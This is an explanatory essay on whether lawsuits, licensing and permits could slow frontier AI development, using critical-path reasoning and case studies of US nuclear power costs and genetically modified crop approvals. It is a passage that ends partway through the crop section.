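# Can lawsuits, licensing and permits slow frontier AI development?

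## What legal friction is and which delays count

Frontier models are the AI models at or near the most capable level at a given time. The companies that train them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are called developers. Developers need text and images that belong to other people, land and electricity for data centres, and permission to sell their products in a given market, all of which ordinary law already governs. Authors sue over the text, residents object to the data centres, and regulators can hold up the products. Some people who fear that advanced AI may escape human control have asked whether everyday obstacles like these could delay it by enough to matter. Others expect the work to continue elsewhere, or wherever the rules don't apply.

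Legal friction means delay or cost that comes from suits, approvals, permits and compliance. Under an outright ban the activity becomes unlawful; under friction it stays lawful and gets slower or dearer. (Enough friction can end an activity all the same, if approval costs more than the product will ever earn.)

Legal friction for AI takes three main forms. Data-rights suits are claims by people who own the material that developers train on, or whose personal details appear in it. Licensing requires an authority's approval before anyone may begin an activity or sell a product. Procedural review covers the environmental assessments, hearings and zoning decisions that a builder must get through before construction starts. Pre-release review, in which a government tests a model before outsiders get access, amounts to licensing if the government can withhold its consent. The US reviews of 2026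 are borderline cases.

### From chips to wide use

Producing a frontier model and putting it to use takes many steps. Manufacturers make the chips, somebody builds a data centre and finds electricity for it, and the developer collects data. The developer then trains the model by adjusting its internal numbers over weeks or months. The chips and their running time are together called "compute". Testing follows, then release, when outsiders get access. Wide use comes last, as firms and households work the model into what they do.

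The physical steps at the start are slow even when no court or regulator interferes. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) that a developer needs about half a year to buy tens of thousands of chips and one to two years to build a data centre for them. A new leading-edge chip factory takes four to five years. Epoch AI also estimates that every tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year between planning a model and deploying it, which would push a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. A legal delay either adds to these times or overlaps with them and doesn't lengthen the schedule.

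| Step | Rough time it takes anyway | Legal friction that can act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Half a year to buy; four to five years for a new factory | Procedural review of the factory |
| Data centre and power | One to two years; two to three at the largest scale | Procedural review |
| Training data | Varies | Data-rights suits |
| Training | Weeks to months | Licensing, if a law covers large training runs |
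| Testing and in-house use | Weeks to months | Little beyond reporting duties |
| Release | Short | Licensing, pre-release review, suits against the finished product |
| Wide use | Years | Licensing of particular uses, such as driverless taxis |

The row for in-house use needs more explanation because a company can use a model long before releasing it. Development means building a model and using it inside the company, and release means giving outsiders access. Developers use their best models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), a guide to the risk reports that new laws require. OpenAI reported six months of safety work between finishing GPT-4 and releasing it, an example cited in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). In that interview study, half of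 the 20 people who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected public deployment. Twenty people is a small sample, but the law in most countries would not stop companies from keeping models in-house, and a model can stay there permanently (*Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, 2025).

A model in that position still contributes to the next one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described Claude as "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) cites his remark among the commercial reasons for keeping strong systems in-house. A rule that takes effect at release therefore does not directly restrict the use of a model still in testing to develop its successor.

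### The proposal to use friction as a brake

*Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy*, a pseudonymous post from around 2022, makes a blunt case for deliberately using regulation to slow AI. It appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many people worried about AI risk write. The writer complained that alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue what people intend) needed time and that hardly anyone was trying to gain more of it. The writer also argued that modern states are very good at burdensome regulation. Zoning rules hold back housing, and defence contracts that guarantee a profit margin on top of costs had, in the writer's view, stalled the aerospace industry.

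The plan was to do the same to AI on purpose. Campaigners would lobby for a government committee on bias and public welfare that had to approve every deployment of a state-of-the-art model. They would also publicise lost jobs and press universities to put AI papers through onerous ethics review. The committee did not need to understand the danger the writer had in mind, because the aim was to create paperwork.

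About a year later the same writer said the post had come out of frustration and careless thinking. The revised proposal would require new systems to be reasonably interpretable (people can work out why a system does what it does) and to pass safety benchmarks. It would eventually add a hard cap on training compute, which would fall over time to offset better algorithms. Delay is now a by-product of a safety test, and the falling cap is a form of pacing, a deliberate limit on how fast frontier capabilities advance. AI company employees asked governments for pacing in a 2026 open letter, which *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist and Khan) assesses.

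*Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, is the best-known defence of the broader idea. It covers a much wider set of measures than law, including researchers' career choices, publication norms and limits on the supply of compute. Three of its claims bear on friction. The first is that societies often hold back valuable technologies. Grace lists nuclear energy, genetically modified food, human cloning and strep A vaccines, for which the US drug regulator barred human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year. The second is that regulators need not understand AI to slow it, because disrupting a complicated activity takes far less knowledge than running it well. The third is that a delay of even a year or two could be very valuable.

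Grace offered the list of slowed technologies as guesses, and it does not separate the effects of law from those of cost, distaste or scientific caution. Grace concluded that slowing AI is probably worthwhile and that thinking about it certainly is. But Grace also argued that the subject is hard to discuss because people habitually treat any obstacle short of a complete one as worthless, even though delays vary in size.

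Matthew Barnett, who writes on AI forecasting, estimated how long regulation might delay transformative AI, aiming more to predict regulation than to recommend it. *Updating my AI timelines*, from December 2022, lowers the expected delay from 20 years to between 3 and 10, a personal judgement rather than the output of a model. It gives a median date of about 2047 for transformative AI, meaning the first year in which the world economy grows by more than 30 per cent, or something comparably large. Barnett would have weakly bet on a date before 2039 if no coordinated delay or unrelated catastrophe intervened and the basic picture was right, so the eight years between the two dates reflect more than regulation. *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, from November 2023, treats substantial AI regulation as the default expectation, even without campaigners.

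### What the sceptics reply

Sceptics reply that the work will move elsewhere. A commenter on Barnett's forecast noted that a tax on AI chips applies only in countries that levy it, and that designers of competing chips could sell untaxed everywhere else. This is an example of leakage, in which activity that lawmakers meant to slow continues in another place, firm or form. The amount of leakage varies a lot between industries, and sometimes one country's rules slow work in other countries too. Jeffrey Heninger's *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* gives the example of US nuclear rules, which seem to have held back reactor research worldwide.

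A related worry is that competitors not subject to a rule will keep going. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), American companies and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would give the lead to China, whose open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) are closing the gap. A 2026 article in Lawfare disputes the view that China is racing as fast as it can. Beijing makes companies file generative models with the government before release, and more than 700 had completed the filing by the end of 2025. It also discouraged its own laboratories from buying Nvidia's H200 chips, which outperform the domestic alternatives. This evidence weakens the claim that rivals will never accept rules, but it also suggests that a country can review hundreds of models without slowing its industry much.

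Zach Stein-Perlman argues in *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation* (2023) that rules applying only in the United States reduce its lead only if they slow progress towards powerful systems. Strong limits on large training runs would do so, but incident reporting or clearer liability need not. It seems to follow that the rules that least harm a country's lead mostly do little to slow development, so a campaigner who wants friction for its own sake can't easily solve the problem of rivals catching up by choosing gentler rules.

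Another commenter told Barnett that regulation would probably delay the broad deployment of transformative AI without much changing when AI could cause a catastrophe. Barnett's definition is open to this objection because it requires economic growth of 30 per cent a year, which depends on wide use, and Barnett expected AI to become competent and dangerous well before then. Predictions of long regulatory delay tend to be about deployment. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026) attributes to regulation nearly all the chance that more than ten years will separate capable AI from its wide use, but its example is the driverless taxi company Waymo, with about five years of regulatory delay.

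It is less clear than sceptics suggest whether delaying a model's release can also slow the earlier stages of development. It could do so by affecting funding. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Willison (2026) quotes, argues that a frontier model earns good margins only until competitors catch up, so each week of delay shortens the period in which the developer recovers its costs. Similarly, in Epoch AI's account, investors fund one increment of compute, see what the resulting products earn, then decide on the next. If that is right, a late release delays the decision about the next data centre, at least until benchmarks or other measures let investors judge returns without waiting for customers.

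Because fewer nuclear plants were built, the industry learned less about how to build them cheaply. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* concludes from this that limits on deployment can slow development over the long run. But it expresses great uncertainty about whether this applies to AI, because developers may be able to make dangerous systems with very little deployment.

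### Measuring a delay

Project planners use the critical path to decide whether a delay matters. It is the longest chain of dependent steps in a project, and it sets the finish date. A step off that path has slack, which is the time it can be delayed before anything else has to wait. The figures in the following examples are invented unless a source is cited.

Suppose training a model takes 120 days and in-house testing takes another 60, so the model is ready on day 180. A government now requires a 30-day review.

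- If the review can start only when testing ends, release moves to day 210. The rule costs a month.
- If the review runs alongside testing, release stays at day 180 and the rule costs nothing.
- If the reviewers insist on a near-final version, which exists only from day 170, they finish on day 200. The rule costs 20 days.

A review generally delays a release by the length of the review minus any time it overlaps with work that had to happen anyway. These delays accumulate if each training run has to wait for the previous model's release. With a 30-day delay per model, the fifth model would then come out 150 days late. If the developer starts training each new model without waiting for the last one to clear, all five come out 30 days late.

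The same reasoning applies to buildings. Suppose a data centre needs 18 months of construction and a power supply that takes 30, with work on both starting together. A six-month zoning fight that holds up construction doesn't delay the opening, because the finished building would have waited a year for power anyway. A 15-month fight delays the opening by three months. Builders can also create slack on purpose. Epoch AI mentions that companies can begin seeking permits before they have the funding.

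A second calculation deals with rivals. The frontier reaches a given level of capability when the first developer gets there, so

$$T = \min_i\,(t_i + d_i)$$

where $t_i$ is the date at which developer $i$ would finish without friction, $d_i$ is the delay that friction adds, and the minimum runs over all developers. Say the leader would finish in month 12 and its nearest rival in month 15. Without friction, $T$ is 12. A six-month delay to the leader alone puts the leader at month 18, the rival gets there first in month 15, and the frontier has moved by three months. Three of the six months have gone into changing who leads.

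Suppose the law binds both companies equally, but a third developer outside its reach would finish in month 17. The two bound companies finish in months 18 and 21, so the frontier moves to month 17, five months later than without the law. However long the legal delay, the shift can't exceed the gap between the leader and the first developer the law doesn't cover. The AI researcher Shayne Longpre told Fast Company Middle East in 2026 that the best closed models, which outsiders can use only through the company that made them, lead open-weight ones by about three to six months. If so, a rule that delayed every closed developer but no open-weight ones would move the frontier by at most about three to six months.

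The formula's weakest assumption is that each developer's date is independent of the others. Rivals learn from the leader's publications and can train their own models on the outputs of a released one. If the rival in the example always finishes three months after the leader's release, then delaying the leader by six months also delays the rival and the frontier by six months. Development and release also need separate calculations. A release rule can make $d$ six months for the public date and zero for the date when the company's own researchers start using the model. For most arguments about danger, the internal date matters at least as much as the public one.

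Applying these tools to an actual case means answering four questions. The first is which step the friction slowed, and whether that step was on the critical path. The second is how long the delay lasted. The third is how much of the delay the rules caused. This is usually the hardest to establish, because projects run late for many reasons and ordinary variation is large. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, against a typical one to two years, so a permit dispute of several months could be hard to detect within that variation. The fourth is how much of the blocked activity leaked, meaning it moved elsewhere. If a rule stops 100 units of activity in one country and 70 reappear in another, the global reduction is 30.

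## Nuclear power: how construction became slow and expensive

Nuclear power comes first on Grace's list of technologies that societies have held back. Plants that US utilities started in the late 1960s cost $1,000 or less per kilowatt of capacity, in 2010 dollars. Plants they started ten years later cost nine times as much, according to *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), published by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Nobody began another American reactor for about three decades after 1978.

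It is much harder to establish how much of this the law caused. Regulators added requirements throughout the 1970s, but in the same decade borrowing became more expensive, growth in electricity demand slowed, and builders managed many of their sites badly.

### Why delay costs so much

Analysts usually compare plants by overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if it were built overnight, with no interest to pay. In practice, owners borrow for years before a plant sells any electricity. This interest matters far more for nuclear plants than for gas plants, because construction accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the cost of nuclear electricity, while fuel can account for up to 70 per cent of the cost of electricity from gas.

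Suppose the builder spends an overnight cost $C$ evenly over $T$ years at an interest rate $r$. The debt on the day the plant opens is

$$C\,\frac{e^{rT}-1}{rT}$$

For an invented plant with an overnight cost of $6 billion, this gives:

| Construction time | Total at 4% interest | Total at 10% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $6.8 billion | $8.2 billion |
| 12 years | $7.7 billion | $11.6 billion |

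At 10 per cent, doubling the construction time raises the interest from $2.2 billion to $5.6 billion, even if the construction work is the same. The real figures were worse. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) reports from government data that interest made up about 35 per cent of the total cost of American plants begun in the mid-1960s and about 65 per cent for those begun a decade later. In the formula, thirteen years of construction at 14 per cent gives roughly the 65 per cent share.

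A delay also costs more when it comes late. A hearing that holds up the project for a year before work starts adds little, because the owner has borrowed little, but the same delay adds more than $800 million once the $8.2 billion plant is complete. American law at the time put a major decision at that point. A utility needed one licence to start construction, which it could get without a full design, and a second to switch the plant on.

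### How the American programme stalled

Until about 1970, nuclear power followed the pattern of a normal new technology, with each doubling of total capacity cutting the cost per kilowatt by a roughly constant fraction, according to Korzekwa's *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (2023). Manufacturers sold some of the first large plants under "turnkey" contracts, which fixed the price of a finished plant in advance. According to Devanney's *Where did the turnkey contracts go?*, only one of those plants cost more than $2,000 per kilowatt in today's money. But costs had begun to rise before the big legal changes. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* cites a government estimate that they rose 15 to 20 per cent between March 1967 and March 1968, partly because of more expensive labour, materials and credit, which also raised the cost of coal and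 oil plants.

The first large legal shock came from a lawsuit over a plant on Chesapeake Bay. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force from January 1970, required federal agencies to weigh the environmental effects of their decisions. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then licensed reactors, had looked at little beyond radiation. Campaigners sued, and in July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled for them in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1971). The commission had to revise its rules in four respects and take the initiative in considering the environment at every stage, rather than wait for opponents to raise objections at a hearing. The court also applied the act to plants begun before 1970, because they still needed permission to operate.

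The commission stopped licensing reactors while it rewrote its rules. The pause lasted 18 months according to Wikipedia's *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission*, and two years according to Ted Nordhaus's *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, published by the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power. The ruling affected 88 reactors that were then seeking permits, under construction or awaiting a licence. Nordhaus calculates that reactors completed under the new rules took more than two years longer than earlier ones and cost about 25 per cent more. His before-and-after comparison does not separate the effect of the ruling from the effects of other changes in the early 1970s. The suit did not stop the Chesapeake Bay plant that had prompted it. The plant received its first operating licence in 1974 and was generating power a year later.

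Regulators then kept adding requirements and seldom removed any, a process critics call the regulatory ratchet. The number of official guides to acceptable reactor design and construction rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Many of the additions had good reasons. Nobody had considered earthquakes in nuclear plant design until a utility proposed a plant near the San Andreas fault, and IFP gives a similar account of tornadoes. Each time engineers learned of a new way for a reactor to fail, the regulator required another layer of protection.

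New requirements did the most damage when a plant was already half built. A designer can easily leave room in a beam for a pipe, but once the beam is in place, the builder may have to cut it, strengthen it or reroute the whole piping system while other crews wait. Because nobody could predict the final scope of the work, owners often had to hire contractors on "cost-plus" terms, which reimburse costs and add a profit, giving contractors little reason to economise. A 1980 survey of workers at nuclear sites found that they lost 11 hours a week waiting for materials and tools, about 8 to crowding and coordination with other crews, and nearly 6 to redoing work. Regulation caused only some of this lost time.

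One episode shows why regulators rarely loosened nuclear rules once they had tightened them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over licensing in 1975, later proposed to exempt materials with very low levels of radiation from its controls. Five states responded by banning such waste from their landfills, dozens of environmental groups sued, and the NRC suspended the policy. According to Korzekwa, regulators are cautious because people blame them for approving something that goes wrong, but give them little credit when an approved project goes well and don't hold them to account for rejecting a good one.

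In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania suffered a partial meltdown. About two million people living nearby received an average radiation dose roughly a sixth of that from a chest X-ray. The NRC stopped issuing licences for a time and introduced hundreds of new requirements, which also covered plants under construction and in operation. About a third of the US fleet was under construction at that point, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*. Reactors under construction at the time of the accident and finished afterwards had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants and a median construction time 2.2 times as long.

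The new safety rules explain only part of the 2.8 figure. IFP reports an estimate that they added about 10 per cent to the labour cost and 15 per cent to the material cost of a new plant. The rest must come from rework, disruption and the choice of plants in the comparison, since many of the reactors still unfinished in 1979 were already in trouble. Costs also varied widely. The second reactor at St Lucie in Florida, completed after the accident, took six years and cost about $3,100 per kilowatt, while ten other reactors cost between $6,000 and $11,000 per kilowatt.

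Utilities cancelled 120 reactor orders between 1972 and 1982, according to Reason's *The New Nuclear Energy Revolution*. About 40 per cent of all American cancellations came before Three Mile Island, which is one reason to doubt that the accident and the response to it alone ended the industry. Utilities had placed many of those orders because they expected electricity use to grow rapidly, but growth slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis. Rising costs gave them more reason to drop plants they no longer needed. In Washington State, the estimated cost of one group of plants rose from $4.1 billion to more than $24 billion, and the public utility building them abandoned them and defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds.

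### Vogtle and the attempts to fix licensing

In the 1990s the government replaced the two licences with one. An applicant now submits a complete design and receives permission to build and operate in one step, which should remove the risk of being refused permission to operate after the plant is built. Four reactors tested the new system, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia and two at V.C. Summer in South Carolina. All four used the AP1000, a new Westinghouse design with fewer parts than older reactors.

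The Vogtle project finished seven years late and $17 billion over budget, and the owners of V.C. Summer gave up in 2017 after spending more than $9 billion (Pendleton, Levite and Dalton, *New Nuclear Responsibility*, 2025). Regulation contributed in two ways. First, in 2009, seven years after Westinghouse had applied for approval of the AP1000 design, the NRC required the containment, the thick steel and concrete shell around the reactor, to withstand an aircraft strike. Second, the single licence covered a finished design, so builders needed several further approvals whenever they departed from it. They had to depart from it often because the designers had packed the AP1000's systems too closely to install.

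The US energy department's account of Vogtle, as summarised by Pielke in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, emphasises four other failures: components that failed tests 40 to 80 per cent of the time and needed rework, late and incomplete modules, too little engineering before construction began, and a workforce with no recent experience. The lack of experience is partly a delayed effect of the earlier friction, because a country that builds no reactors for thirty years loses the people who know how to build them. Unit 4 cost less than Unit 3, so some of the skill came back.

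In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to overhaul its regulations and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. This time limit mainly shortens the wait before construction, when the owner has borrowed little. According to Pielke, the backfit rule, which governs the NRC's power to impose design changes on plants already licensed or under construction, remains in place. Pielke proposes that Congress allow such changes only if the NRC finds a substantial hazard. If the history above is right, Pielke's change would matter more than faster decisions on applications.

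### The quarrel over cost data

Researchers agree that the cost of nuclear power rose steeply in the United States but disagree about whether it rises wherever reactors are built. In *A reactor-level analysis of busbar costs for US nuclear plants, 1970-2005*, Koomey and Hultman (2007) examined the busbar cost (the cost of electricity as it leaves the plant) of 99 American reactors. They found that cost forecasts for the next generation of reactors were so far below historical medians that planners should not rely on them without further justification. The Vogtle reactors in Georgia later cost far more than forecast.

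In 2010 Arnulf Grubler found that reactor construction costs had also risen in France, despite its single state utility, standard designs and strong political support. They rose much less steeply than American costs. Grubler blamed the technology itself, because each new generation of reactors was larger and more complex, with more redundant safety systems.

Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Nordhaus replied in 2016 with a much larger data set. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* summarises their data, which cover 349 reactors in the United States, France, Canada, West Germany, Japan, India and South Korea, or 58 per cent of all reactors ever built. The rise in American costs was unusual. Costs elsewhere mostly rose less and later levelled off, and in South Korea they fell. The three concluded that nuclear power has no inherent tendency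 to become more expensive.

Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, in *A Reply to "Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors"*, criticised both the data and the method. Overnight cost leaves out interest, which is a large part of what an owner pays. The French figures, taken from the state auditor, omitted about €10 billion of engineering, labour and other costs, and with interest the true total was €106 billion, not €73 billion. The American data included small demonstration reactors from the 1950s that had little in common with later plants. South Korea was the only country where costs were falling in the modern era, and its figures came from its own nuclear utility without an independent audit. They also objected that the data were not public, though the Breakthrough Institute now offers them for download.

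Both camps have a point about which measure to use. Overnight cost, which excludes interest, better shows whether a plant takes more work and material than it used to. Total cost determines whether anyone orders a plant and reflects most of the harm from delay, so a study that leaves out interest will understate what slow approvals cost. The critics' case about the data is strong for France and reasonable for Korea, but it doesn't remove the large difference between the United States and everywhere else.

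### How much of the rise regulation caused

The most detailed attempt to find the causes is by Eash-Gates and colleagues, who started from the construction costs of 107 American plants. Each time total US capacity doubled, cost per kilowatt more than doubled. The usual explanation is that every American plant was different, so they repeated the exercise for the four standard designs that utilities had built in the largest numbers. Costs rose within each one, and in three of the four the first plant was the cheapest. (Even plants of the same design differed in their details, so this is not a perfect test of repetition.)

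They then broke the cost of one common design into 61 accounts and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs caused 72 per cent of the rise. These cover support such as engineering, supervision, scheduling and temporary buildings, rather than the concrete, steel, equipment and manual labour that make up the plant. The government database behind the figures lists the growing number of safety rules, rework, rigid quality checks, low morale and managers preoccupied with inspections as causes, but it does not estimate how much each contributed.

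To get numbers, the team modelled the containment building from its design drawings. Its direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and they divided the increase among three causes:

- About 30 per cent came from safety staff and inspectors interrupting work on site.
- About 30 per cent came from research and development, mainly a new design with a steel shell five times as thick.
- The remaining 40 per cent or so came from a decline in workers' performance that no rule had directly required, for reasons such as poor morale and missing tools.

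Between 1976 and 1987, the rate at which nuclear construction workers installed steel fell by 40 per cent and the rate for concrete fell by 50 per cent. Their productivity fell five to six times faster than that of American construction as a whole. At Vogtle and V.C. Summer, crews placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than the industry's cost guidelines assumed.

The 30 per cent estimate covers forty years of changes to one building, whose direct costs made up only 3 to 4 per cent of the plant's. Writers often quote it as regulation's share of the whole rise in nuclear costs, as IFP does for the years 1976 to 1988. The estimate probably understates regulation's influence, since safety goals also shaped the new design, and constant changes to the rules may have caused some of the poor morale and idle time.

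*Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) models two plants entering service in 1987, a well-run one that takes 72 months to build and a typical one that takes 98, to estimate who caused the gap. The regulator accounts for 22 per cent of the extra cost and 13 per cent of the extra time, or a little over three of the 26 months. Design and management teams cause 41 per cent of the extra cost, and late equipment causes 40 per cent of the delay. These shares depend on the model's assumptions, such as attributing to the regulator all the rework that results from starting with an incomplete design. The model also can't measure the cost of rules that both plants had to meet, which was large by 1987.

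| Estimate | What it compares | What it assigns to regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Eash-Gates and colleagues | One building, 1976 and 2017 | About 30% of the rise, from on-site interference alone |
| Forsyth and colleagues | Good and typical plants, both 1987 | 22% of extra cost, 13% of extra time |
| Nordhaus | Plants before and after Calvert Cliffs | 25% higher cost, over two years' delay |
| A 1980 study that IFP cites | Late 1960s and mid-1970s | A 176% increase in plant cost |

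The estimates differ so much mainly because they compare different things. A study of two plants built under the same rules will find that management matters most, while one that spans a decade of new rules will put more weight on regulation. The history supports both explanations. Nordhaus concedes that labour and material prices, the lack of standard designs and a system that let utilities pass their costs on to customers all played a part, while Koomey and colleagues agree that the response to Three Mile Island raised costs. They mostly disagree about whether the industry would have stalled without that response, given weak demand and high interest rates. High interest rates also made regulatory delays more expensive. A two-year wait costs far more at 14 per cent than at 4, so the extra interest can't be cleanly attributed to either regulation or interest rates.

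### South Korea and China as a test

Reactor costs fell in South Korea and China, which suggests that strict safety rules alone do not make reactors unaffordable. South Korea's first commercial reactor, begun in 1972, cost about $3,500 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars. Two begun in 1997 cost $1,690, and the latest in the data, begun between 2008 and 2013, cost about $1,760 to $2,060. The comparable figure for Vogtle is $7,730. In China, the cost fell from about $5,180 per kilowatt for a plant begun in 1987 with French technology to about $1,300 for the newest domestic design, according to Pielke, who takes the Chinese figures from a 2025 study by Liu, He, Qiu and Kammen.

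The principle that radiation exposure must be "as low as reasonably achievable" can't by itself explain why American civilian nuclear plants are so expensive. Critics of American regulation often blame it, because a regulator can always find one more reduction to ask for. But every country has adopted the principle, and so has the US Navy, which has often kept its reactor-powered submarines on budget.

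The test has weaknesses. The Korean costs have not been independently audited, and in 2012 and 2013 a scandal over falsely certified parts delayed several Korean plants, which suggests that some of the savings may have come from inadequate checks. Chinese suppliers sell nuclear-grade components for about half the price of imports, so the fall in Chinese costs may be due more to manufacturing than to regulation. The Barakah plant in the United Arab Emirates, which a Korean company built for a foreign customer, is perhaps a better comparison. It ran about 25 per cent over budget, and its fourth unit cost half as much as its first.

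The cheaper programmes keep the design the same during construction, and usually a single organisation builds it repeatedly. The head of France's state utility recalled that when engineers had a good idea for an improvement, managers saved it for the next series of reactors and changed nothing on the current one. American builders could not do that, because the regulator could require changes at any time and dozens of utilities were buying different plants from four vendors. Strict rules that keep changing, in a fragmented industry, are therefore a much better explanation for slow and expensive construction than strictness alone.

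### What countries gave up

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), also by Heninger, estimates the resulting losses. For the United States, it assumes that nuclear plants under better rules could replace a fifth of the country's electricity, or about 800 terawatt-hours a year, at $20 per megawatt-hour less than coal. This would save $16 billion a year, prevent about 20,000 early deaths a year from air pollution and avoid about $30 billion a year in climate damage. If the plants replaced gas instead, they would save almost no money directly, prevent about 2,000 deaths a year and avoid about $20 billion a year in climate damage.

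These totals are rough. The $20 is a judgement, supported in part by the unaudited Korean costs, and gas has replaced so much American coal since 2010 that the lower figures now describe the realistic choice better. The German estimate is more reliable because Germany actually closed its plants. Shutting half of them added about $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year. The benefit from less waste and a lower risk of accidents was $0.2 billion.

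The sums show that a society can turn down a great deal of value, but not that any company did, because a utility can't charge everyone who benefits from cleaner air. Korzekwa regards this as the biggest reason to doubt that the case demonstrates resistance to strong temptation, and expects the value of AI to be easier for its makers to capture.

### Which of these conditions AI shares

Legal and regulatory obstacles were so effective against American reactors because several conditions reinforced one another. A plant sits on one site, where opponents can target it and the denial of a permit can stop it. Its owner borrows for many years before earning anything. Regulators could change the requirements during construction, and utilities that gave up on reactors could sell the same electricity from coal or gas.

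AI partly shares the first condition, because large data centres are also fixed, visible and need local permits. But officials can recognise a reactor early in its construction, whereas they may struggle to tell a data centre that trains a frontier model from one that updates a search engine.

The second condition holds much more weakly for AI. Developers and their partners spend heavily before they earn, but a data centre goes up much faster than a reactor. By the interest formula above, at 10 per cent, stretching an 18-month project to two years adds less than 3 per cent to its total cost. If the same six-month delay comes after the owner has spent all the money, it adds about 5 per cent. An American reactor owner in 1980 could face a delay of several years at higher rates. Developers stand to lose more from giving up their lead to competitors than from the added interest, so they have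 a reason to push on or build elsewhere in cases where a utility would have cancelled.

Rule changes midway through a project are also less of a threat to AI developers than to nuclear builders. Training runs are too short for many new rules to arrive during one, and a developer can often add a safeguard to a finished model without rebuilding it. The closest equivalent to tearing out concrete would be an order to remove material that a model has already learned from, which might force the developer to retrain the model.

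The availability of coal and gas probably mattered most. A utility that cancelled a reactor lost its deposit but went on selling power from other sources, often more cheaply. A company that sells the most capable AI model can't easily fall back on an older one, and if it drops out, its customers can go to a rival. Moderate extra cost was enough to make American utilities leave nuclear power, but the extra cost would have to be far higher, relative to the expected return, to make a leading developer leave AI.

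## Genetically modified crops: approval costs and uneven spread

American farmers adopted genetically modified (GM) crops, whose DNA scientists have altered in the laboratory, while much of the world held back. With nuclear power, the United States was the one that held back, ordering no reactors for decades while South Korea and China kept building them. Farmers planted 1.7 million hectares of GM crops in 1996 and 170 million in 2012, according to *A Meta-Analysis of GM Crops Regulatory Approval Costs* (Phillips and Williams, 2023). Six countries had 92 per cent of the 2012 area. Soya, maize, cotton and canola (a type of rapeseed) took up nearly all of it, and almost every variety could survive a weedkiller, resist insects, or both.

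Most countries license genetically modified crops, but Phillips and Williams point out that regulators have rejected few if any of them outright on health or environmental grounds. Companies gave up on many crops and countries because approval took too long or cost more than the seed would earn.

### What a developer must submit, and to whom

Regulators approve a single "event", meaning one particular insertion of new DNA into a plant. If a company inserts the same gene at a different place, it needs a new approval. For each approval, the company has to show exactly what it inserted, that the new protein is neither toxic nor likely to cause allergies (often with a 90-day feeding trial in rats), and that the harvested crop has the same composition as an ordinary one. It also runs field trials to see whether the plant harms insects it isn't meant to kill or passes its genes to wild relatives.

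Breeders of ordinary crops have usually needed an assessment only in the country where they first sell the seed. A GM crop also needs approval wherever people or livestock will eat it, because grain from thousands of farms ends up in the same silos and ships, and tests can detect very small traces. A country that has not approved the crop can turn back a whole cargo. The maker of StarLink, a GM maize that US regulators had allowed only in animal feed, paid more than $120 million to settle lawsuits after the maize turned up in human food. Journalists put the total damage at nearly $1 billion, according to *Genetically Engineered Crops*, a 2016 review by the US National Academies.

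An importing country can delay planting in an exporting one. If the importer's regulator starts its review only after the exporter has approved the crop, the developer waits another two to three years. In the mid-2000s Monsanto withdrew a GM wheat because American farmers feared that foreign customers would refuse it.

Developers can sometimes work around approval delays. Before Japan approved their GM canola, Monsanto and AgrEvo kept the harvest separate and sold it within North America. This brought adoption forward by two years, a gain worth more than C$100 million.

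### What approval costs

Companies often complained about approval costs, but nobody published careful estimates until the mid-2000s. Kalaitzandonakes, Alston and Bradford gave initial findings from confidential company data in *Compliance Costs for Regulatory Approval of New Biotech Crops* (2006) and published the full study in *Nature Biotechnology* in 2007. They interviewed scientists and regulatory staff, reviewed ten years of applications for GM maize, and added up the cost of each test. Approval in ten markets cost between $7.1 million and $14.4 million for an insect-resistant maize and between $6.2 million and $14.5 million for a herbicide-tolerant one.

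Four items made up 60 per cent of the variable costs: growing plant tissue to test, comparing its composition, producing and analysing the new protein, and mapping the inserted DNA. The study left out profits lost to delay and the cost of keeping unapproved grain separate, according to *Compliance Costs for Regulatory Approval of New Biotech Crops* (2007), a summary by ISAAA, which promotes these crops.

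Phillips and Williams list almost the same range, roughly $6 million to $15 million, for each market separately. Both ranges can be right only if one set of tests serves nearly every country, so that each extra country adds little cost. If so, their estimate of $55 million for seven countries, which multiplies an average single-market cost by seven, is probably too high. They expect some savings from applying in several markets at once, and warn that their 49 estimates may not be independent.

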